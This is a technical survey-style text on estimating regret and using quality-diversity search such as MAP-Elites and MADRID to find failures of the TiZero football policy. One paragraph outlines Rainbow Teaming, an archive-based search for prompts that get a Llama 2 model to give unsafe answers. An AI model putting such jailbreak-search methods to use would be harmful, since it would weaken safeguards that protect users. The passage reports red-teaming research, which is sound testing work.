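In PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues train the reference, an agent called the antagonist, alongside the protagonist, the agent they want to improve. Both play the same levels, which an adversary builds. The adversary and the antagonist each receive a reward equal to the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. An impossible level gives them no reward because both agents fail on it. If faster solutions bring more reward, they get the most from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the adversary has to build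 harder levels as the protagonist catches up. In a large maze designed by a person, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 18% of trials, while agents trained against a reward-minimising adversary never succeeded.

If training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist together respond as well as possible, the protagonist's worst-case regret is as low as it can be, a goal called minimax regret. A tester freezes the protagonist and uses the same scheme to search for the level where its regret is highest.

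PAIRED's practical estimate is less safe, however, because it can overstate regret in a game with chance. To reduce noise, it subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best. Suppose no policy can score from some position more than half the time, and both agents score exactly half the time. At least one of four antagonist runs scores with probability 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94, so the estimate averages 0.44 although the true regret is zero. Samvelyan and colleagues avoid this by averaging both terms.

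### The numbers in football

Since each run counts +1, 0 or −1, every value lies between −1 and 1, and regret lies between −2 and 2.

| Reference in team A | Target in team A | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | No goal | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| No goal | Concedes | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| Scores | Concedes | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Concedes | Concedes | −1 − (−1) = 0 |

The same regret of 1 can thus mean that the target misses a chance from which the reference scores, or that the target, playing against a copy of itself, concedes a goal that the reference avoids. The second case occurs, for example, when a TiZero player shoots into its own net.

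The simulator involves chance, so the same shot from the edge of the penalty box can end in several ways. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore average over four runs, which allows values between those in the table. One level reached 1.75, which means the differences over its four runs add up to 7 out of a possible 8. This can happen in only two ways. Either the reference scored in all four runs and TiZero conceded in three and drew one, or the reference scored in three and drew one and TiZero conceded in all four. In both cases, the reference almost always scored from a starting position where TiZero almost always conceded.

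On around 90% of the levels the search produced, a reference policy that is weaker overall did better than TiZero, which makes these levels much more informative than a list of defeats. But a difference estimated from four runs is noisy. If both policies score half the time on a level and otherwise draw, the true difference is zero, but the estimate is 0.5 or more about one time in seven. A search that keeps the highest of many such estimates will keep some that are high by chance, so the final levels need fresh runs.

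### What reference policies miss

If no reference avoids a mistake, the estimated regret is zero and the position looks hopeless. That could happen here, because 48 of the 51 references are saved copies from TiZero's own training run and may make the same mistakes. The other three are bots, which regularly pass to teammates in better positions. TiZero seldom does this, and a tester who had only the saved copies might never have noticed.

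The estimated regret also depends on which references are used. Samvelyan and colleagues found higher regret with copies from later in training, while the bots gave results similar to those of copies from the middle of training. Comparing two football systems by their average regret therefore makes little sense unless both faced the same references. Even then, team B would differ, because each system supplies its own.

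The estimate also mixes errors in attack and defence. With $v^{\theta}$ again as team A's score when both sides play perfectly,

$$\text{Regret}^{\theta} = \big[V^{\theta}(\pi^*, \pi_T) - v^{\theta}\big] + \big[v^{\theta} - V^{\theta}(\pi_T, \pi_T)\big].$$

The left bracket is the value the target concedes when defending as team B. The right bracket is how far the target's game against itself falls short of perfect play for team A. If team A has an open goal, $v^{\theta}$ is 1, and a miss puts the whole regret of 1 in the right bracket. If a sound defence would have prevented a goal, $v^{\theta}$ is 0. A target that then concedes to the best response but draws with itself also has a regret of 1, all of it in the left bracket. The right bracket can be negative when the target defends so poorly that, playing against itself, it does better as team A than it would under perfect play.

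Nobody knows $v^{\theta}$ for a football position, so the tester can't compute the two parts. As a practical check, the tester can have other policies defend against the successful reference. If one of them stops the attack, the target's defence was at fault. If none does, the tester has learned little, because the attack may have been unstoppable or the defenders may all share the same weakness.

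### Estimates without a reference

Without a reference policy, regret has to be estimated from the target's own runs. Many training algorithms also fit a value network, which predicts from an observation how much reward is still to come. The two most common substitutes for regret both use this prediction, written $\hat V(o_t)$.

Positive value loss measures how often a run goes better than predicted. At each step, the prediction error is

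$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(o_{t+1}) - \hat V(o_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and γ the discount factor. The score adds up later errors with shrinking weights, keeps only positive totals and averages them over the $T$ steps of the run:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\, \delta_k,\; 0\Big).$$

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the weights shrink. Maximum Monte Carlo compares the predictions with $R_{\max}$, the highest total reward that the policy has ever earned on the level:

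$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \big(R_{\max} - \hat V(o_t)\big).$$

Here the policy's own best run takes the place of the reference.

Both formulas are poorly suited to finding faults. If the target always blunders on a level and the value network has learned to predict this, results are never better than predicted and positive value loss is zero. $R_{\max}$ is then also the score of a blunder, so maximum Monte Carlo is about zero too. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, make a similar criticism about training. A level gets a high score only if the agent has a good run or does better than predicted, and this rarely happens on the hardest levels. The two formulas exclude impossible levels, but for the same reason they also exclude solvable levels on which the target always fails.

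In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both scores on a simulated robot that navigates around obstacles using distance readings. They ran a trained policy on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, divided evenly into ten bins by how often the robot reached its goal. They then reran the policy on all 2,500 and compared each level's scores with its success rate and its "learnability", which is highest for levels the policy solves about half the time.

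Maximum Monte Carlo showed no correlation with learnability and a slight positive one with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the policy had already mastered often got high scores. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network causes these poor results, because a robot that sees so little of its surroundings can't predict its reward well. For a tester, Maximum Monte Carlo's correlation with success rate is the worse result. Regret on a solvable level falls as the success rate rises, so the score should fall too.

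### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues propose to train on learnability directly. If the policy solves a level with probability $p$, its learnability is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$. They argue that this product roughly measures expected improvement, because $p$ is the chance that a run gives the agent a success to learn from and $1-p$ is how much it can still improve. They also cite earlier proofs that, in two simple learning settings, picking the level with the highest $p(1-p)$ gives the largest expected improvement per step. Finally, they note that the product is the variance of a win-or-lose result, so it is high where the policy is inconsistent.

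That is a good argument when training a policy, which needs some successes to learn from, but a frozen policy no longer learns. The table compares the scores on levels where success earns 1 and failure earns 0.

| Level | Success rate $p$ | True regret | Failure rate $1-p$ | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rarely solved | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
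| Solvable, but never solved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Learnability gives the worst real fault the same score as a mastered level. The failure rate, $1-p$, ranks real faults correctly but also puts impossible levels at the top. Rutherford and colleagues found that $1-p$ worked as well as learnability in training when they allowed only solvable levels, but did badly when they admitted unsolvable ones, because training concentrated on those. They could check solvability in the single-robot task, but with four robots they checked only each robot's own path, which doesn't show that all four can get through without blocking each other. They also left true regret out of the four-robot comparison because it is hard to measure there.

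Learnability in this form needs a win-or-lose task. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) extends it to other rewards by using the variance of the total reward over repeated runs. Both versions assume an environment without chance. In football, a long shot that goes in half the time for every policy, and otherwise leads to no goal, would have a variance of 0.25 even though it contains no mistake.

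### Regret that no policy can remove

True regret also has a weakness, because the best policy for a level may depend on facts the target can't see. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other. Choosing the correct arm earns 1, and choosing the wrong arm earns −1. An agent that guesses averages 0, while a policy made for that maze gets 1, so the regret is 1 in both mazes, and the agent can't learn anything that reduces it in both.

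Suppose the other levels are ordinary mazes that give a reward of 0.9 when solved. Their regret cannot exceed 0.9, so an adversary that maximises regret ends up choosing only the T-mazes. The agent then stops improving on ordinary mazes that it could have learned to solve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

They also built a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. A correct pull earns 1 and a wrong one −1, but both rewards are ten times as large on levels where the agent isn't told the answer. Guessing on those levels gives a regret of about 19.7, while regret on levels that show the answer is at most 2. Training on the levels with the highest regret therefore produced an agent that was almost never shown the answer and couldn't use it when it was.

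Their remedy, ReMiDi, first trains on the levels with the highest regret. It then freezes what the agent does in any situation that could arise on those levels, drops the levels that look the same, and repeats this on the rest. In the lever game, the new agent always pulled the correct lever when it could see the answer, and it guessed as well as the old one when it couldn't. A simulated four-legged robot scored 257 at walking after ReMiDi and −50 after ordinary regret training. Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to show the problem, and they say that stagnation has rarely mattered in earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate to cause it.

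A frozen policy can't stagnate, but a search can still fill up with levels where the target had to guess. Reference policies don't prevent this by themselves. A reference that always turns left has an estimated regret advantage of 1 over a guessing target in the left-hand maze but a disadvantage of 1 in the right-hand maze, so it is no better over the pair. A tester who suspects hidden information can rerun the reference on levels that look the same to the target and see whether the advantage persists. Hidden information is less likely to explain TiZero's failures than the maze agent's, because TiZero's observations include information about the ball and the players on both sides.

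### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate regret better without training a separate reference. It splits the regret of a single action into an error in the estimated value of the current state, a loss of immediate reward and a loss of future value. The paper argues that positive value loss covers only the error in the value estimate, and its score adds the error of a model that learns to predict the next state. Combined with a measure of how training on one level helps with others, this score raised the average success rate in unfamiliar mazes by 22% over a leading method after the same number of training updates. This is evidence of better training, which tests the regret estimate only indirectly. The next state is also hard to predict wherever the environment is random, even if the policy plays perfectly.

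Mead and colleagues have an idea that suits fault-finding better. Let $V(s)$ be the exact reward that the policy can expect from state $s$ onward. For a run through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ in an environment without chance,

$$\text{Regret} \;\ge\; \max_{0 \le t \le T}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t)\Big) - V(s_0).$$

If the policy expects a return of 0.3 at the start and later reaches a state from which it expects 0.9, the regret is at least 0.6, assuming no discounting and no reward on the way. This is because another policy could repeat the same actions up to that state and continue from there. A gap like this therefore reveals an advantage that the policy could have secured every time but usually doesn't.

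In practice, $V$ has to be estimated by the value network, which may overestimate the value of some states. Mead and colleagues average over shorter stretches of the run to limit the effect of these errors. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage, is set to zero on any level the agent has never solved, so it also misses consistent failures. In mazes where the agent sometimes needs a key to open a door, it led to much better training than positive value loss or maximum Monte Carlo. Learnability did poorly there, perhaps because it depends only on the final result. The inequality doesn't apply directly to football, where repeating the same actions won't reliably lead to the same position.

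Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, compare an agent with itself. In their system, published in August 2026, a language model writes small games as computer code, adds a hint to each and then learns to play them. The regret of a game is

$$\bar r(\text{game with hint}) - \bar r(\text{game without hint}),$$

where each term is the average score over 16 plays. The agent with the hint serves as the reference policy. In one puzzle, the hint raised the average from 0 to 1, and in another from 0.30 to 0.65. If the agent succeeds without help or fails even with it, the difference is small.

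A hint can also mislead, and for the two smaller models the measured regret was below zero for long stretches of training. Liu and colleagues count negative values as zero and give regret 40% of the weight in the final score. The other 60% rewards games that the agent wins about half the time. With this score, the largest model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 55.9 for a score based on recent changes in success. Part of the difference between the two scores may come from the 60% component, so the comparison doesn't show how much the hints contributed.

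Hints also bring back the T-maze problem. The hint "turn left" produces a large regret in a maze where the agent could only guess. Liu and colleagues forbid hints that reveal the exact answer, and their proof that the game leads to an optimal agent relies on strong assumptions, including that the agent can learn to do without hints whatever it does with them. Their method also needs an agent that can read. TiZero takes in 268 numbers per player and has no input for hints, so a tester would have to retrain it to accept them and would then be testing a different policy.

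## How does quality-diversity search produce many different failures?

An ordinary optimiser that maximised estimated regret would give a tester only one level, a football position in which the target policy plays badly. The result wouldn't show whether the policy has other faults or where on the pitch it plays well. After fixing that fault, a developer would have to run a new search to find the next.

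Repeating the search has limited benefit because most optimisers settle on a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes this problem in the design of soft robots. An earlier project had evolved robots of many shapes, but the variety came from separate runs, and the robots within each run mostly looked alike. They also rarely contained the stiff, bone-like material, one of four available, although the researchers tried many settings to encourage it. A search for failures could get stuck in the same way and return many variants of the same own goal.

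Quality-diversity search produces many different failures by keeping the best solution of each kind. The tester decides beforehand how solutions should differ, and the search looks for a good solution of every kind.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune's method, MAP-Elites, is simple and widely used. The user supplies a way to write a solution as a list of numbers $x$, a fitness function $f(x)$ that measures its quality, and a descriptor $b(x)$ that returns a few of its features. For a robot, the fitness might be its speed, and the descriptor its height and weight. The method then works as follows:

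1. **Grid.** Divide the range of each feature into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell, and the grid of cells is the archive.
2. **Random start.** Generate some random solutions and put each in the cell that matches its descriptor. If two belong in the same cell, keep the fitter one.
3. **Select.** Draw one of the stored solutions, called elites, with equal probability for each.
4. **Mutate.** Copy it and change the copy at random, for example by adding Gaussian noise to its numbers.
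5. **Evaluate.** Measure the fitness and descriptor of this child.
6. **Replace if better.** Store the child if its cell is empty or if it is fitter than the current occupant. Otherwise discard it.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out. The child only has to beat the occupant of the cell where it lands, which may not be its parent's cell. A football level with a regret of 0.5 can therefore stay in the archive in a cell near the halfway line, even if a cell near the goal holds a level with a regret of 1.75.

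Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to detect patterns in both halves of an eight-pixel image. The descriptor was a network's connection cost and how far the network divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm, an older diversity method and random sampling on all four measures, including the quality of the single best network, which was all the conventional algorithm optimized.

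The ancestry of the elites suggests why. Most had a parent in a nearby cell, but their earlier ancestors often came from distant parts of the grid. MAP-Elites keeps unremarkable solutions that lead to much better ones, known as stepping stones, because each is the best found so far in its cell. Mouret and Clune call their data preliminary, and they chose a problem already known to be deceptive, meaning that the way to the best solution leads through worse ones. An ordinary optimiser can be better at finding the peak of a smooth problem that has only one.

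Some cells may stay empty, either because no solution fits them or because the search failed to find one. In football no cell has to stay empty, because every ball position is possible and the tester can place the ball directly in any cell. Mouret and Clune remark that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when one can step through the feature space like this, since an exhaustive search would do. But the ball accounts for only two of a level's 42 numbers, and the other 40 determine whether the position exposes a mistake. Finding a severe level for each cell is therefore hard, even though filling the grid is easy.

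### Adapting the noise

Plain MAP-Elites adds the same kind of noise throughout the search, which can leave whole regions of the grid unexplored. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a descriptor that adds up many of a solution's numbers. If those numbers vary independently, high and low values mostly cancel out, so nearly all random solutions land in the middle of the grid. The more numbers a solution has, the harder the grid's outer cells are to reach.

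The remedy borrows from CMA-ES, an optimiser that draws each batch of solutions from a normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(m, C)$. The mean $m$ sets the centre of the search, and the covariance matrix $C$ sets how widely the samples spread in each direction and which numbers in a solution tend to change together. After each batch, CMA-ES ranks the samples, moves $m$ to a weighted average of the best ones and adjusts $C$ to favour the directions that produced them. In football, if regret rose when the ball and a striker moved forward together, later samples would tend to move both.

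The combined method, CMA-ME, runs several such searches, called emitters, which all add their solutions to one archive. The most useful type, the improvement emitter, first ranks the samples that filled an empty cell, in order of fitness. It then ranks the samples that replaced a cell's occupant, in order of how much they improved on its fitness. If no sample in a batch changed the archive, the emitter restarts from a randomly chosen elite.

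This ranking matters as much as the adaptive noise. On two test functions with 100 variables, MAP-Elites filled about 15% of the cells, even though Fontaine and colleagues had tuned its noise level by trying 101 values. Improvement emitters filled 21% and 26%. Emitters that ranked samples by fitness alone filled less than 4%, because they kept converging on the same peak.

Fontaine and colleagues also evolved policies for Hearthstone, a two-player card game. Each policy was a network with 104 weights, and the descriptor consisted of the average hand size and the game length. Each method ran five times and tried 50,000 policies per run, with 200 games for each policy.

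| Method | Best win rate | Cells filled | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 43.4% | 16.5% | 15,275 |
| MAP-Elites | 48.6% | 21.2% | 30,122 |
| CMA-ME | 64.1% | 28.9% | 63,396 |

The QD-score sums the fitness of all elites, on a scale without negative values, so it rises when the search fills more cells or improves the elites in cells it has already filled. CMA-ES, which searched only for the best policy, found a weaker best policy than any of the other algorithms. Fontaine and colleagues suspect that fast, aggressive strategies won a few games early on and drew the search into a local optimum. On the smoother of the two test functions, which has a single peak, CMA-ES did find the best solution. How much diversity helps find the worst failure thus depends on how misleading the regret scores are along the way, which a tester can't know in advance.

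### The MADRID algorithm

In MADRID, the solution is a level, its fitness is the target's estimated regret, and its descriptor is the position of the ball, which falls into one of 160 cells on the pitch. Samvelyan and colleagues add an axis for the reference policy whose score stands in for the unknown optimum. With 51 reference policies, the archive has 160 × 51 = 8,160 cells. In plain pseudocode:

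```
create an empty archive with one cell for every pair
    (ball position, reference policy)
for each reference policy R:
    store some random levels with their estimated regrets

repeat:
    draw a stored level θ together with its reference policy R
    θ' = θ + Gaussian noise
    regret' = value of R against the target on θ'
              - value of the target against itself on θ'
    cell = (ball position in θ', R)
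    if cell is empty or regret' > the regret stored there:
        store θ' and regret' in cell
```

The last line stores the new level itself in the archive, which corrects a slip in the published pseudocode. That version stores only the level's descriptor, and Samvelyan repeats this in his thesis. The descriptor gives the position of the ball but not of the 20 players, so a program that stored only the descriptor could neither replay the failure nor mutate it. Mouret and Clune's original pseudocode correctly stores the solution.

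In the experiments, CMA-ME took over drawing and mutating levels, with four improvement emitters and a noise setting of 0.1. Random starting positions span 1.8 units along the pitch and 0.8 across it, so the noise is about an eighteenth of the range along the pitch and an eighth of the range across it. A typical mutation therefore moves every player modestly.

The extra axis stops levels found with one reference policy from replacing those found with another. Suppose a late copy of the target produces a regret of 1 from some ball position and a simple bot produces 0.75. A grid without the extra axis would discard the bot's level because its regret is lower, even though it might show a different mistake.

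But the axis also keeps searches with different reference policies separate. A child level always inherits its parent's reference policy, so a severe level found with a bot is never tried with a saved copy of the target, although it might be just as severe. A tester could add this check with little extra computation. A new level needs eight short runs, four with the reference policy in team A and four with the target in team A. Trying a stored level with another reference policy takes only four, because the target's score against itself stays the same.

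### Four iterations by hand

Suppose the grid has four ball positions, the left and right sides of team A's own half and of the far half. With two reference policies, a bot and an early saved copy of the target, the archive has eight cells. The regret values in this example are invented.

| | Own half, left | Own half, right | Far half, left | Far half, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bot, at the start** | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | empty |
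| **Saved copy, at the start** | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The ball starts close to the centre spot in several of these levels, so a small shift can carry it into another cell.

| Iteration | Level drawn | Where the child lands | Its regret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saved copy, far half, left (0.75) | Same cell | 0.50 | Discarded, because the occupant has 0.75 |
| 2 | Bot, own half, left (0.25) | Bot, own half, right | 0.50 | Replaces the level with −0.25 |
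| 3 | Bot, own half, right (0.50) | Bot, far half, right | 0.25 | Fills the empty cell |
| 4 | Bot, far half, right (0.25) | Bot, far half, left | 1.50 | Replaces the level with 0 |

The stepping stone is the child from iteration 3. Its regret of 0.25 is lower than its parent's and well below 0.75, which had been the highest in the archive since the start, so an optimiser that kept only the best level would have discarded it. MAP-Elites stores it because its cell was empty, and mutating it once produces the most severe failure in the archive. In football, for example, the target might play a bad pass in one run out of four on this level. If the noise then shifts a single defender, the target might play the same bad pass in nearly every run and concede a goal.

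After four iterations, the bot's row contains 0.25, 0.50, 1.50 and 0.25, while the saved copy's row hasn't changed. The average over the filled cells has risen from 0.14 to 0.44.

The football experiments support this account, since a version that kept the archive but drew every new level from scratch fell behind as the search went on. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of archive for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, with ten risk categories on one axis and ten attack styles on the other. About 92% of the 100 prompts in the final archive drew unsafe answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The search did better than versions that wrote every prompt from scratch or only mutated prompts within their own cell.

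### Which parents to choose

Each evaluation requires several simulated matches, so mutating every elite equally often seems wasteful, because some might be much more likely than others to produce children that stay in the archive. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to identify such parents. They wanted to improve the search for failures, but they ran their tests on standard benchmarks, a simulated arm with 128 joints and two simulated walking robots.

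One quality-diversity method keeps solutions in an archive without a grid. It scores each solution by its average distance, in descriptor space, from the three nearest solutions that are at least as fit, and regularly removes the lowest-scoring ones. A child can therefore enter the archive and be removed many generations later.

Calamita and colleagues found that the parents whose children entered the archive were often not the ones whose children stayed there. The difference was clearest when parents were compared by the length of their line of ancestors. Parents with short lines had more children that entered the archive, while parents with long lines had more that were still there 1,000 generations later.

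However, favouring fitter parents did not improve the search when Calamita and colleagues tested it on one of the walking robots. With a moderate bias, the top-ranked parent was about seven times as likely to be chosen as the bottom-ranked one, and the QD-score was about the same as when all parents had equal chances (4.04 million against 4.02 million). With a strong bias, the top-ranked parent was about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, and the QD-score fell by 43.6% in an archive of 1,024 solutions and by 64.4% in one of 4,096. Favouring parents with either long or short ancestries made no measurable difference.

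In the larger archive, the strong bias reduced coverage of the descriptor space from almost 100% to 52%, while the best solution stayed about as good. If failure searches behave the same way, a tester who mutated mainly the worst failures would still find the worst one but lose about half the variety. CMA-ME's gains don't contradict this, because it changes how the search mutates a solution, and its emitters restart from elites drawn with equal probability.

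### What counts as different

The descriptor determines which failures the archive treats as different. With ball position as the descriptor, two levels count as different failures if the ball starts in different places, even if the target makes the same mistake in both. Samvelyan and colleagues observed that TiZero's players always sprint. In defence, this helps slow-moving opponents get past them, and in attack it spoils their shots. These failures belong in different parts of the grid but probably have the same cause.

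Different failures can also fall into the same cell. If the target can either score an own goal or hesitate in front of an open goal from the same ball position, the archive keeps only the level with the higher regret for each reference policy. Smaller cells would preserve more of these failures, but they would also produce more duplicates and need more runs to fill.

The number of filled cells is therefore not the number of faults. To identify the faults, Samvelyan and colleagues watched the highest-ranking levels and described 11 kinds of mistake by hand. Ball position is still a practical choice because it is easy to compute and the resulting map is easy to read, but it records only where the ball starts. The mistake may come a hundred steps later at the other end of the pitch.

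A descriptor can instead capture what happens during the run. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) records video of each run and passes selected frames through CLIP, a network that turns images into lists of numbers. In a battle game with 160 units on each side, the descriptor has 2,560 numbers, far too many for a grid.

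An archive can instead have cells that move. Each cell has a centre, and a solution belongs to the cell with the nearest centre. If a new solution is farther from every centre than the two closest centres are from each other, it becomes a centre and replaces one of those two. The cells therefore spread out over the behaviours that actually occur. In a wrestling game between soft robots, archives with fixed centres filled an average of only 4.6 of their 20 cells.

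In the battle game, the video descriptor led to more varied play than the units' positions or a hand-made descriptor based on unit health and battle length. This comparison is partly circular because Anne and colleagues measured variety with the same video descriptor. A tournament between the best strategies of each version provides better evidence. The strategies evolved with the video descriptor did significantly better than those evolved with the other two.

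### Evolving both sides

Searching for failures of a frozen policy keeps one side of the game fixed. This is right for finding that policy's faults, but the evolved opponents may be weak against other policies. Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites (GAME), the method for which Anne and colleagues developed their video descriptor, evolves both sides in turn. It fixes a set of blue strategies and evolves a small archive of red strategies against each. It then fixes a varied selection of the red elites and evolves blue strategies against them. Unlike in MADRID, a child can face a different opponent from its parent's, so a trick that works against one opponent gets tried on others.

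The wrestling game shows that evolving against fixed opponents can produce weaker robots. A robot scores by staying closer to the centre of the arena than its opponent, and against a slow opponent, extra speed soon stops improving the score. Robots evolved against fixed random opponents stayed slower than those evolved with GAME and lost to them in a tournament, although the fixed-opponent set covered slightly more of the behaviour space (42.5% against 38.8%).

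The result was similar for Hearthstone decks. GAME's decks were significantly better in 7 of 10 comparisons with decks from a one-sided search against a single fixed deck, and the other three showed no significant difference. But GAME covered only 27% to 38% of the descriptor space, while the one-sided search covered 62% to 72%. GAME divided its 1,000 cells among 50 opponents, 20 for each, and found similar decks against many of them.

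GAME's results depend on which elites it fixes as the next opponents. The original version groups the elites by their videos and takes the fittest from each group. This can favour elites that faced weak opponents, because the method compares fitness scores earned against different opponents.

*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) proposes first holding a tournament in which all 1,000 elites play all 50 previous opponents. For each elite, the method ranks the opponents by how well the elite did against them. It then groups elites with similar rankings and selects the elite with the best average result from each group. Two strategies count as different if they do well against different opponents, even if they look similar on video. A variant called Pareto starts from the elites that no other elite equals or beats against every opponent.

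Comparing whole sets of strategies requires new measures, because a high score may only mean the other side was weak. Anne and colleagues therefore have the final sets from all versions play one another and compute six metrics. The table gives the median of each metric over 20 runs for the cats in a cat-and-mouse game, where the cat is fast but turns slowly. The two sides' scores in each game add up to 1, and a cat's score above 0.5 means it caught the mouse.

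| Metric | What it measures | Ranking | Pareto | Video groups | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Share of all opponents beaten by the best single strategy | 56.7% | 52.6% | 42.0% | 39.5% |
| Elo score | Highest position in a skill rating that gives more credit for beating strong opponents | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.1% | 92.1% |
| Robustness | Worst result of the strategy whose worst result is best | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
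| Coverage | Share of the groups of similar rankings in which the set has a member | 58% | 56% | 48% | 55% |
| Expertise | Result against the hardest opponent when the set may pick its best strategy for each opponent | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Adversarial QD-score | Fewest opponents needed to beat every strategy in the set at least once | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The largest difference was in expertise. In a typical run, for every mouse in the tournament, the cats selected by ranking included at least one that could catch it. With the video groups, at least one mouse escaped every cat. All four versions had the same budget of 1.5 million evaluations for evolution and selection, so extra computing doesn't explain the gap.

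The ranking method's win rate was the best or within a point of the best on both sides of all three games, including Pong and a game with two pursuers and two evaders. Grouping by video did no better overall than choosing opponents at random, which suggests that strategies that look different don't necessarily pose different problems.

The games and the networks that played them were small, and three opponents were usually enough to defeat even the most varied sets. The metrics also take a lot of computation. For each game, 4,000 strategies on one side had to play 4,000 on the other, which required 16 million evaluations.

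Coverage was the least informative of the six measures. Among the pursuers, randomly chosen sets had the highest coverage, at 55%, but the typical one could not counter at least one pair of evaders and had an expertise of 0.49. The sets selected by ranking covered 52% and had an expertise of 0.58.

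## What did the search find in a football system trained for 45 days?

The paper that introduced MADRID tested it in one game, Google Research Football, an open-source simulator built on an existing football game engine. It enforces the usual rules, including offside, penalty kicks and cards, and a match lasts five minutes. At each time step, every outfield player takes one of 19 actions, such as running in one of eight directions, sprinting, passing, shooting or making a sliding tackle.

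Full matches with eleven players a side are hard to learn. In *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained seven standard methods against the simulator's built-in bot. Five of them won 95% to 99% of matches with five players a side but only 45% to 60% with eleven, and the other two never won in either format. The five that won learned much the same style, in which one player dribbled at the weak point of the defence and shot while its teammates distracted the defenders.

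### How TiZero learned to play

In *TiZero*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained a team to play the full game from random weights, without recordings of other players. Untrained players hardly ever score, so a reward for goals alone gives them almost nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore designed a ten-stage curriculum. In the first stage, the team and the ball start close to the opponent's goal, and the opponents are slow and tire quickly. In later stages, play starts farther from the goal against stronger opponents, until the team has to beat a complete side. The opponent in each stage is a copy of the team from the stage before.

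Lin and colleagues also added small rewards and penalties to the 1 point for scoring and −1 for conceding. A team earned 0.0001 for each time step in possession and 0.05 for a successful pass before a goal. It lost 0.001 when its players crowded together or when one of them left the pitch.

After the curriculum, training alternated between two kinds of self-play. The team first played 80% of its matches against its latest saved copy and the rest against older ones, until it won 80% of the time. It then played against the whole pool of saved copies, meeting copy $j$ with probability

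$$p_{\text{sample}}(j) = \frac{(1-p_j)^2}{\sum_m (1-p_m)^2},$$

where $p_j$ is its chance of beating that copy. It therefore met a copy it beat half the time 25 times as often as one it beat 90% of the time. Once its average win rate over the pool passed 80%, a new copy joined the pool and the cycle began again. The pool never contained a team from outside TiZero's own training.

TiZero trained for 45 days on 800 CPUs and two GPUs. Lin and colleagues then ran many matches among its saved copies and six rival systems. The table compares TiZero with the hardest built-in bot and with TiKick, the strongest earlier system, which had learned from recorded matches.

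| | TiZero | TiKick | Hard built-in bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 85.0% | 54.3% | 15.6% |
| Matches lost | 6.5% | 23.5% | 59.6% |
| Goals per match | 3.42 | 1.79 | 0.52 |
| Passes per match | 19.2 | 7.0 | 11.5 |
| Assists per match | 1.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

In October 2022, TiZero also led a public leaderboard with a win rate of 95.8%. It was excellent by the usual standards, and its players seemed to work together, with more passes and assists than any rival team.

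### The set-up and its cost

Samvelyan and colleagues froze this policy and searched MADRID's grid of 160 ball positions and 51 reference policies for 5,000 iterations, with three random seeds. Each level lasts at most 128 steps, about 13 seconds of a five-minute match.

The reference policies were less varied than one might expect from their number. They consisted of 48 saved copies of TiZero and the built-in bot at three difficulty settings. Song and colleagues note that the difficulty setting mainly changes the bot's reaction time, not its strategy.

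Samvelyan and colleagues describe MADRID as fast compared with methods that train an opponent, but a run took about 8.5 days on one GPU and ten CPUs. Their description suggests a separate run for each reference policy and seed, which would make 153 runs and take about 1,300 GPU-days and 13,000 CPU-days. Training TiZero took far fewer GPU-days (90) but far more CPU-days (36,000).

### What the two baselines isolate

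The experiment compared MADRID with two simpler searches. The random baseline draws levels from scratch and keeps no archive of the best ones, so it is a weak competitor. Its average regret, which measures how badly the system plays on an arbitrary level, stayed just below zero.

Like the random baseline, the targeted baseline draws every level from scratch, but it stores the worst one for each cell, as MADRID does. Any advantage over the random baseline therefore comes from storing those levels. Part of that advantage is luck, since the estimates are noisy.

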